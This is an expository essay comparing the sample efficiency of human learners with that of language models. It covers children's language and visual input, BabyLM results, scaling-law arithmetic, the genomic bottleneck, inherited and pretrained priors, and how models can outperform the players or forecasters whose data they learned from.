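In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on human-sized amounts of text, caps that text at 100 million words, about as many as a child has encountered by age 13. The cognitive scientist Michael Frank told Stanford Engineering that a 16-month-old has probably heard 15 million words. The table compares these figures with the K2-Horizon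 corpus, which would be about 16 trillion words if it were all English prose.

| Learner | Words so far | Size of the K2-Horizon corpus by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 16-month-old (Frank) | 15 million | 1.1 million times as large |
| 13-year-old (BabyLM) | 100 million | 160,000 times |
| 18-year-old (Patel) | 200 million | 80,000 times |

Estimates of how much language people hear are rough. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which children under four heard only a few million adult words a year, while Patel's rate gives nearly 12 million. Patel puts the gap between a model and an adult at close to a million-fold, but that requires a training corpus of about 200 trillion tokens, several times larger than any published one. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the gap at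 10,000- to 100,000-fold, which fits the published corpora better.

These ratios compare how much data each learner received, not how much each needed. A model's corpus also covers things the 18-year-old never learned, such as contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. A model trained on much less of the same corpus could be only slightly worse.

People also learn new skills quickly partly because they already know a lot. The LessWrong post describes a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple video game with ladders, monsters and keys. Players normally finished it in under 2 minutes, but they took over 20 minutes when the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognize them. A trained model has a similar advantage, since it can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once. The fairest comparison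 is therefore between a child and a network that both start with little knowledge.

### What children see

Children get more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has already taken in far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in four years:

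2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, is 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has received about 57 times as much data. Tripling the child's total to reach the age of 12 raises that factor to 173.

The LessWrong post revises several of these assumptions. Its main correction is to lower the estimate of what a human nerve fibre carries from 10 bytes a second to about 10 bits, based on measurements of guinea pig retinas. The post also accounts for the overlap between what the two eyes see and uses a larger corpus.

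| Assumption | LeCun's value | Revised value | Ratio of vision to text at age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 173 |
| Text corpus | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 43 |
| Signal per nerve fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second | 5.4 |
| Contribution of two eyes | 2 times one eye | 1.2 times one eye | 3.2 |
| Waking time | 173 million seconds | 200 million seconds | 3.8 |
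| Size of a token | 16 bits as stored | 4 bits of information | 15 |

The last change raises the ratio again because it counts only the unpredictable part of the text, but the post makes no similar adjustment for vision beyond the retina's own compression. A child who spends an hour in a familiar bedroom receives about 43 billion bits by this estimate, and could have predicted most of them. If a good compressor could shrink the retinal signal by another factor of 15, the child's advantage would disappear.

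Patel estimates a very different total for everything a person senses before adulthood, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which is well below the size of a current text corpus. The estimates differ mostly in how many tokens they assign to each second of experience. A total of 100 billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 per waking second, while the revised estimate of 12 million bits a second is 3 million tokens per second at 4 bits per token. Nobody knows which rate better reflects what a child can learn from a second of looking, so the ratio of a child's data to a model's can't show whether vision makes up for the missing text.

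### People who are blind or deaf

Blindness from birth doesn't severely limit a person's general intelligence, as it should if children learned so well because of how much they see. Patel makes this point, as does Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in a comment on the LessWrong post. Byrnes thinks, though he hasn't checked the figure, that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. If so, a blind 12-year-old has received less than a sixth as much information as the text corpus contains, rather than 15 times as much.

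However, the size of this drop depends on vision's share of the data. The post includes a guess that hearing, touch and the sense of movement together might double the total. Blindness would then remove only half of the data, and blind people would be much weaker evidence about the effect of data quantity.

Studies of blind children also support the argument, because they show how much a child can learn about sight without having it. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a young blind girl who used words such as "look" sensibly. When they asked her to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. For her, looking meant exploring with her hands. She had worked out this meaning from conversation and touch, without anyone teaching it to her directly.

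Byrnes extends the claim to people who are both deaf and blind. The best-known example is Helen Keller, who began learning words through finger spelling at six and later graduated from college. But Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old. People born deafblind are harder to compare, because the conditions that cause deafblindness often cause other disabilities.

Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent. This is less convincing, because a deaf child with signing parents can take part in conversation all day. Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and those who get no accessible language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar. Losing most visual data therefore seems to harm language less than losing early conversation does.

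All of these people had contact with the world. Blind children move around, handle things, and find out what happens when they drop them. Their success is evidence against the idea that the volume of visual data explains human learning, but not against Gopnik's view that acting on the world is essential.

### Models trained on child-sized data

Researchers can also give a model only as much language as a child gets. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, a news report by Wilkins from August 2026, summarized this research but described no new experiment. It drew on an *MIT Technology Review* article based on interviews with researchers, including Frank. Frank said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator".

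*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) measured what such models learn. Children aged 6 to 36 months from twenty English-speaking families had worn cameras that recorded their daily lives. The researchers trained a separate GPT-2 on the transcripts from each family, and another on all the transcripts together. Most of the tests checked whether a model gave the better of two sentences a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

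| | Average single family | All 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of transcribed speech | 142,000 | 2.8 million |
| Grammar | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| Applying properties of a category to a new member | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Knowledge of everyday situations | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Correlation with people's judgements of word similarity | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The amount of speech seems to matter more here than the number of families it comes from. When Feng and colleagues kept the total at about 730,000 tokens, models trained on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 families all scored between 56% and 60% on grammar. Models trained on up to 200 million words of conversation written by GPT-4 improved more on meaning and world knowledge. Transcripts of real speech probably leave out much of this knowledge because the speakers can see what they are talking about. For example, a child holding a block can understand "Put that one on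 top", but the sentence doesn't mention blocks, so a model can't learn about them from it.

Even the full set of transcripts, at 2.8 million tokens, contains only as much language as a child hears in a little over two months, at Frank's rate of 15 million words in 16 months. The experiment therefore shows which skills start to develop first, but not what a model could learn from everything a three-year-old has heard.

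BabyLM comes closer to that amount, with one contest limited to 10 million words and another to 100 million. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading models from the smaller contest as of 8 September 2026, the best of which overall came from an AI system that ran the research itself. The ten models scored 67% to 73% on a grammar test where guessing gives 50%, and 36% to 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge where guessing gives 37.5%. Relative to guessing, the models again did better on grammar than on knowledge, though they were also trained on written material.

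The organizers also let competitors test two of Frank's proposed explanations for the gap, sensory experience and social interaction. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry that added pictures beat the organizers' own baseline models, and none that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries. This is weak evidence against either explanation, because few teams entered these contests and exchanging text with another model is a poor imitation of interacting with a parent.

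Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, reviewed BabyLM and related work. They found that models trained on realistic data generally do worse than people on grammar, and that making the data more childlike has mixed effects. They also doubt that the comparison with children is as close as it looks. Only about 10% of the training data for the winner of the second BabyLM challenge was speech to children, and most of the models were trained on their data 3 to 10 times over. A model trained on 100 million words ten times has processed a billion words, five times Patel's figure for an adult.

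BabyLM's organizers originally defended repeating training data by arguing that people can learn again from their memories, but they later set a limit of about ten passes through the data. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody had justified the comparison with memory. Byrnes adds that people usually aren't paying attention to anything new while they replay a memory, so their replay takes the place of some fresh data.

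*The Richness of Experience*, a Princeton University study published in *Science* in November 2026, suggests that repetition matters a great deal. Uri Hasson's team used recordings made in children's homes during the children's first thousand days. They trained each of eight models on what one child had heard, in the same order, as raw sound cut into 20-millisecond pieces. The model learned to predict what came next. At the end of each simulated day, the team trained it on that day's recordings again, to imitate what sleep does for memory. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) describes the method.

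The models took about a year of simulated time to learn the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as children. Models that heard only some of the recordings learned far fewer words, and models without the evening repetition struggled even when they heard plenty of speech.

This is the best evidence that a child's own experience can be enough for a network with no built-in knowledge of language. An earlier result supports the same conclusion for word meanings. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a fairly simple network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child. It learned to match many words to objects. Given four pictures, it picked the right one 61.6% of the time for 22 familiar concepts, as PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience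 of a single child* reports, and 34.7% of the time with new pictures.

Recognizing words is a much smaller achievement than holding a conversation, but these results mean that the gap differs between skills. A network may need little more data than a child does to learn early vocabulary, but it needs more for grammar. Nobody has yet trained a model that can explain a plan or follow an argument as a teenager can using only as much language as a child receives.

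### Whether a larger brain explains the gap

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain is very large. It has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The LessWrong post compares this with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for one of the largest models, which would make the brain up to about 15 times larger if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Evolution could increase the brain's size more easily than its data, because a lifetime limits how much anyone can experience.

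Patel replies that size can't make up enough of the difference, and the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues shows why. Suppose a developer has chosen the best balance between N parameters and D tokens for a fixed amount of computation. Making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter must then leave the loss unchanged. The first change lowers the size term, A/N^a, by about a% of itself and the second raises the text term, B/D^b, by about b%, so

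a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the text term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with a text term that is 1 + b/a times as large. It then needs less text by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

This factor is 7.1 with the corrected exponents (0.3478 for a and 0.3658 for b) and 8.5 with the original ones (0.34 and 0.28). Patel rounds it to about 10. A model 15 times larger, like the brain in the comparison above, would still need about a quarter as much text.

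The saving is greater for models that developers deliberately kept small. The table applies the corrected formula to two models and compares the remaining text with Patel's 200 million words, or about 270 million tokens.

| Model to match | Tokens it used | Tokens an infinitely large model would need | Compared with an adult's 270 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 190 billion | 700 times as much |
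| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 90 billion | 340 times as much |

Part of the enormous raw gap for a model like Llama 3 thus exists because its developers chose a small network to save money on running it. But even a model of unlimited size would need several hundred times as much data as a child. Patel concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

That conclusion extrapolates the formula far beyond the experiments behind it, which used models of up to 16 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that adding parameters never changes how much a model gains from text, but Xu and colleagues found that it does when text is scarce, and very large models trained on little text overfit. The formula's constants also describe only one way of training. Kim and colleagues estimated that better methods reduce the data needed fivefold when only 200 million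 tokens are available, which is close to a human lifetime of language. Nobody has built a brain-sized network and trained it with methods suited to scarce data, so we don't know whether it would do much better than the formula predicts.

Loss is also a strange measure to apply to people. Language models were already better than humans at predicting the next token by 2022, according to the LessWrong post. For an infinitely large model trained on an adult's share of language, the corrected formula predicts a loss of about 3.5, or a probability of about 3% for the true next token, compared with Chinchilla's 14%. A person might guess tokens no better than that and still be able to plan a journey or find the flaw in a contract. The calculation shows that current methods can't match Chinchilla's loss with a child's share of text just by using a larger model, but people may not need a loss that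 low to think as well as they do.

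## What evolution could have passed on through the genome

People may need less text than even an infinitely large model because they inherit nervous systems that evolution has shaped for hundreds of millions of years. If that inheritance is a kind of training data, comparing a child with an untrained network is unfair. But almost everything a child inherits biologically has to fit into its DNA, which limits what evolution could have passed on.

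### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. There are four possibilities for each, which takes 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or just under 0.8 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* would be right for a file that uses a whole byte for each base pair.)

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated how much space a list of the human brain's connections would take. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, so it takes 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. With 10^14 synapses, the list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, even without the strength of each connection. The table compares this with the roundworm *C. elegans*.

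| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 100 billion |
| Synapses | about 7,000 | about 100 trillion |
| Capacity of the genome | 200 million bits | 6.2 billion bits |
| Space needed for the wiring | 91,000 bits | 3.7 million billion bits |

The worm's genome could hold its wiring plan 2,000 times over, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome is about 600,000 times too small to hold the brain's wiring plan, and it also has to provide for the rest of the body. It can't contain the words of any particular language either. *AI Learning Efficiency* notes that genes don't vary with the language people speak, so whatever children inherit for language has to work for every language.

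However, a genome doesn't have to list connections if it contains rules for making them. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires a billion neurons as easily as a hundred. Zador also mentions the rule of finding the network that plays Go as well as possible. This rule fits in one sentence and leads to a network with millions of parameters, but finding that network takes a great deal of learning.

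Most large structures have no short description, and neither does a long list of unrelated facts. At 4 bits per token, the genome's 6.2 billion bits could hold about 1.5 billion tokens of text, less than a ten-thousandth of the K2-Horizon corpus. So evolution can't have given children the contents of anything like a training corpus, but it could have given them a compact way of learning from a small one.

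### Growing a network from a small code

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested what can pass through it by using a small network to generate the connections of a larger one. In their simplest experiment, each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that help real neurons connect to the right partners. The small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced nearly the whole large network.

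To find a good code, the researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections, and rebuilt the large network from it. They repeated this 500 times, then tested the rebuilt network on new images without further training.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy of the rebuilt network | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
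| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on both tasks. In the first row, a code of 1,973 numbers produced a network with 636,010 parameters that could read digits "at birth". A network for the video game BeamRider still played well after roughly 3,500-fold compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to networks with feedback connections. These networks performed as well as directly trained ones and were much more compressible.

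These ratios are far below 600,000. But the smallest code that can distinguish all the neurons grows only with the logarithm of their number, so larger networks might be much more compressible. Nobody knows whether a brain-sized network would still work after that much compression.

The experiment shows that a small code can carry the results of earlier learning, as the genome would have to if evolution were a source of training data. On the photographs, the rebuilt network started at a higher level but did not learn faster from there. It improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had already reached that level. A code from the handwritten digits even made learning to recognize clothes slightly slower.

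Some codes did help with new tasks. A code from the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the trained connections did, though it used 92 times fewer values. When the researchers passed on only the first layer, the code worked better than copying, and the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. Compression also seems to remove tricks that work in only one setting. A simulated cheetah that learned without compression often moved by tumbling or sliding on its back. With fivefold compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

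In this method, what the large network learns goes back into the code, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic because animals can't write what they have learned into their genes. Natural selection works only through survival and reproduction, so finding a good code takes enormous numbers of lives.

### Wiring, learning rules and drives

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring. Related species of deer mice, for example, dig very different burrows even when a foster mother of the other species raises them. The wiring often provides a framework that experience fills in. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but the map's contents depend on where they are. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces as soon as they see some, but they have to learn to tell individuals apart.

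This argument fits people less well, as Zador partly concedes, because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Innate wiring explains well how a colt can walk within hours of birth, but not how a student learns algebra.

Evolution could also have supplied a good learning rule, which may need very little space in the genome. Karpathy's small language model and its whole training procedure fit in 200 lines of code. Patel compares evolution to choosing a model's loss functions and general settings, and each child's learning to training the parameters.

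Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks the loss and reward functions may matter most. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with Patel, he says developers like simple training goals, such as predicting the next token. He suspects the brain has many specific goals that apply to different areas and switch on at different ages, together acting as a curriculum.

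One difficulty is that people can have feelings about things that didn't exist when the brain evolved, such as shame about a mistake on a podcast. Marblestone's answer draws on a theory by Steven Byrnes, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also describes. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets goals and rewards. Suppose the steering subsystem makes a person flinch whenever something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Part of the learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch from everything else the person knows. Eventually the word "spider" alone can cause some fear. Evolution had to provide only a crude detector, a reflex and a way of learning to predict the reflex.

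This would help explain how such a small genome can have such large effects. Patel remarks that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up little space. Marblestone's main evidence comes from surveys of cell types in the mouse brain. The regions in the steering subsystem have many more unusual cell types than the cortex, as one would expect if evolution had wired them for particular purposes. But this doesn't show that those circuits make learning efficient. Marblestone calls the idea a hunch and says that settling it will require a complete map of a mouse brain.

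### A video game without familiar cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment with a disguised video game. The researchers altered the game to keep players from using different kinds of prior knowledge, and measured how much each kind helps. Players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster, but nobody told them this. A different group of 120 people played each version.

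| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background that hides where one can walk or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Same background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
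| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All cues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

The last row may understate the difficulty, because many players quit before finishing even though the researchers more than doubled the pay. Many participants said they could win only by memorizing the game.

To check whether the disguised versions were harder for any learner, the researchers gave similar disguises of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when it was disguised, while the program needed about 4 million either way. The only change they tried that slowed the program was making similar things look different. Its network was designed to treat similar-looking patches of an image alike, so the program did have that one prior.

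The program also had an artificial form of curiosity, which rewards exploration. A standard program without it was still far from finishing after 10 million steps. This supports Marblestone's idea that a simple drive can make a big difference to learning. But the program with curiosity needed over 1,000 times as many actions as people did, so curiosity explains only part of people's advantage.

Priors can also be harmful. In another small game, people saw a princess, assumed reaching her was the goal, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

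The experiment shows that priors matter, but not that they are inborn. Some must be learned, such as the knowledge that keys open doors. The most valuable prior in the game was that distinct objects are worth investigating, and babies have a basic notion of objects by two months. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognize individual objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the earlier a prior appears, the worse players did without it. This could be because the early priors are inherited, or because children learn the most useful things first.

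### Priors that evolution did not supply

A prior can also come from a computer program. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) starts from a statistical model of artificial languages, which are sets of letter strings, and the model favours languages with short descriptions. One such language has the single rule of repeating AB one or more times, so it contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

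The researchers generated many such languages and used them to find good starting values for a network's parameters. They made a copy of the network, trained the copy on a few strings from one language, and tested it on others from the same language. They then adjusted the original so that the next copy would learn that language better. After many rounds, they tested the network on 56 languages it had never seen. It needed about as few examples as the statistical model, and about a tenth as many as an otherwise identical network with random starting values.

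The advantage was much smaller on English. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had said to children, the network with the prior had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better.) The prior could help more when there was less text. Small networks trained on a thirty-second of the corpus had a perplexity of 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. The network with the prior was also better at nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the version of the paper published in 2025, questions whether the method explains how children learn so fast, and the small gain on a realistic amount of English is a good reason to doubt that it does.

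In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale and colleagues (2025) found that such networks acquire reusable mechanisms, such as a way of counting, rather than a general preference for simple languages. Training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. If that is also true of brains, a useful prior might take up very little of the genome.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) gave language models priors without using any language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its neighbours. The researchers used 12 by 12 grids in which each cell had ten possible states, and generated a new random rule for every sequence. To predict what comes next, a model has to work out the rule from the sequence so far.

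They trained models on 164 million tokens of this material and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Models with up to 3 billion parameters reached the same loss 1.3 to 1.6 times faster than models that started from scratch, and their final perplexity was 4% to 6% lower. The automata worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of good web text. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers. Resetting those to random values before the second stage removed more of it than resetting any other part. Gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest, such as a rise from 36.6% to 37.9% on school mathematics problems with 32 attempts per problem.

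For the largest model, this saved about 37 billion of 98 billion tokens of text, although the program that generates the automata is short. We therefore can't use an inherited prior's size in bits to work out how much text it could replace. A genome might contain instructions for making practice data. In many young mammals, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and help wire the visual system.

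These experiments support the conclusion that a learner with suitable priors needs less data. They contradict the idea that only evolution can supply those priors, since pretraining supplies priors too. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for what networks do, because their training has to replace both evolution and an animal's own experience.

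Zador nevertheless expected that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities, and wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Language models have since come to outperform most adults at many language and reasoning tasks without a brain's innate wiring. His prediction may be more accurate for physical skills and for learning from few examples.

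### Impossible languages

Children might still have priors for language that models lack. Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn "impossible" languages, which people could not learn, as easily as real ones. If so, models lack whatever steers children towards human grammar, which could help explain why they need so much text.

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) tested the claim by altering English. Some versions shuffled the words at random, while others had rules that depended on counting words, such as putting a verb's ending four words after the verb. Small GPT-2 models had more difficulty learning these languages than English.

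*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies that the hardest of these languages were simply more complex or random, and that models learned several others almost as easily as English. The reply is strong because shuffled words would be hard for any learner, with or without a prior for human grammar.

Tests in more languages have also weakened the original result. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it, but no threshold separated all the real languages from all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found no stable boundary either, and reported that GPT-2 often learned the impossible version more easily.

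*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much larger difference, with a loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version. However, the result is based on only one model per version. Reversing a text leaves its information unchanged, so a perfect predictor would have the same loss in both directions. A gap this large might come from the set-up, such as a tokenizer designed for ordinary words.

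On balance, GPT-2 seems biased toward orderly patterns but doesn't seem to have people's limits. Larger and newer models might behave differently. The human side of the comparison is also partly assumed. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out that raising children with only an impossible language would be deeply unethical, so nobody can test how badly they would do. Even if models do learn real languages more easily, the reason may be the languages themselves. Each generation of children has to learn them, so patterns that were hard to learn have probably died out.

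### Why each new skill still takes so many examples

Patel objects that if pretraining makes up for everything evolution gave people, a pretrained model should learn each further skill about as quickly as an educated adult. But developers use large amounts of expert work to teach a model each skill, while an adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a textbook problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice. Patel also estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager gets from 20 hours of driving practice and 16 years of experience of the physical world combined.

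The size of this gap depends partly on what counts as learning. A pretrained model can quickly pick up a new programming library by reading about it, but it usually retains what it learned only for that session. Acquiring a skill permanently requires changing the model's parameters, which is slower. Reading also isn't always enough, as the poor results with obscure programming languages showed. Developers may also use more examples than a model needs, because they want professional reliability and can afford the data.

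Even so, the objection counts against the idea that evolution is just missing training data, because models have had far more data than people and still learn new skills slowly. It doesn't count against the idea that people inherited a learning rule or a set of drives. In fact, if people inherited a better way of learning, and pretraining mostly gives models a head start, then models should know a great deal but still need many examples to learn more. Similarly, the rebuilt network that recognized photographs started well but improved no faster than usual.

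If people owe their advantage to a better way of learning, as Sutskever suspects, developers might be able to build one without repeating evolution. McCoy and Griffiths did this on a small scale, since their training changed how quickly a network learned as well as what it knew at the start. But the tenfold saving was for simple artificial languages, and it had almost disappeared once the network had read 8.5 million words of English. Nobody has yet shown a comparable saving for the skills developers now hire experts to teach.

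## Whether a model can exceed the people it learned from

Although models need many examples to learn a skill, they now outperform most people at many tasks. Even if pretraining only teaches a model to imitate, the model imitates many people at once, and their combined choices can be better than any one person's. A perfect imitation of a single weak chess player, by contrast, would also play weakly. Combining people's choices explains some of what models can do, but not how they settled mathematical questions in 2026 that people had failed to answer for decades.

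### How errors cancel out

Suppose three judges each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With 11 such judges, it is right about 92% of the time.

A vote removes only the mistakes that people don't share. Suppose 20% of the questions mislead everyone, and each judge gets 87.5% of the others right. Each judge is right 70% of the time overall, a vote of three is right 76.6% of the time, and no number of judges could do better than 80%. A vote can also do worse than its best member. If one judge is right 95% of the time and the other two 55%, the majority is right only 77% of the time. Voting helps most when people are about equally good and make different mistakes.

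A language model can produce the same effect without a vote, because its probabilities already resemble a poll of its corpus. When a model writes, software normally picks each token at random in proportion to these probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts them before each pick: the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature close to 0 makes the software pick the most likely token almost every time.

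In a hypothetical chess position, 40% of players find the best move. The table shows how often a model that has learned all the players' habits perfectly would find it, depending on whether the other 60% spread across five different blunders or all make the same one.

| Temperature | Five different blunders, 12% each | One shared blunder, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 16% |
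| Close to 0 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

At a low temperature, the model nearly always plays the move that was most popular among the players it learned from. If the players blunder in different ways, that is the best move, even though most of them miss it, but if they share a blunder, the model will nearly always repeat it.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this idea with games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers did not give the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed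 to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player who is 500 points stronger should score about 95% against the weaker one, so the model trained on players up to 1000 was far better than anyone it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, that model did not exceed the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues prove that this must happen if every expert contributes equally in every situation, because a perfect imitator's average result is then the average of the experts' results, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

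Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, the low temperature raised Stockfish's average estimate of the model's chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was over 5 percentage points. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, each in different positions.

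The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the choices of stronger players, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel out. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random mistakes. This is plausible, because players at the same level probably misunderstand many of the same things. But the evidence is thin, since there were only three models and the researchers could measure variety only in common positions, which excludes most of the middle of a game.

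New Lichess players start with a rating of 1500, so none of these models played at an expert level. The researchers acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Choosing the right expert and combining skills

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two ways for an imitator to outperform its sources, besides averaging out their errors. One is to rely on different experts for different questions, which works if people write mostly about what they know.

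Suppose doctors are right about 90% of medical questions and 30% of legal ones, and lawyers are the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each group scores 60%. If doctors write 95% of the medical text and lawyers write 95% of the legal text, a model that imitates what it reads will be right 87% of the time in both fields. It beats both groups on the combined test, even at a temperature of 1, because each group writes mostly about the field it knows. This probably explains much of why chatbots are useful, since hardly anybody knows medicine, tax law and plumbing.

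The other way is to combine skills that no single source combined. One writer might mention who composed an opera, and another where that composer was born. A model that has learned both facts could say where the opera's composer was born, although neither writer did. The paper attributes this to networks' bias toward simple solutions. If the training data are varied enough and include some examples of combined knowledge, learning a general way to combine facts is simpler than learning each combination separately. The experiments were small and controlled, so they don't show how much each effect contributes in a large model.

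By design, the taxonomy excludes "skill discovery", which means learning to do something that none of the sources could do, even in part.

### Pooled forecasts

Forecasting tests averaging on questions whose answers can't be in the corpus, because the events haven't happened yet. Researchers often score a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average of their forecasts is 70%, with an error of 0.09. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts, and the same relationship holds for any set of forecasts. The error of the averaged forecast is therefore never larger than the forecasters' average error, and the improvement is greater when they disagree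 more. The averaged forecast can still be worse than the best individual one, which here has an error of 0.01.

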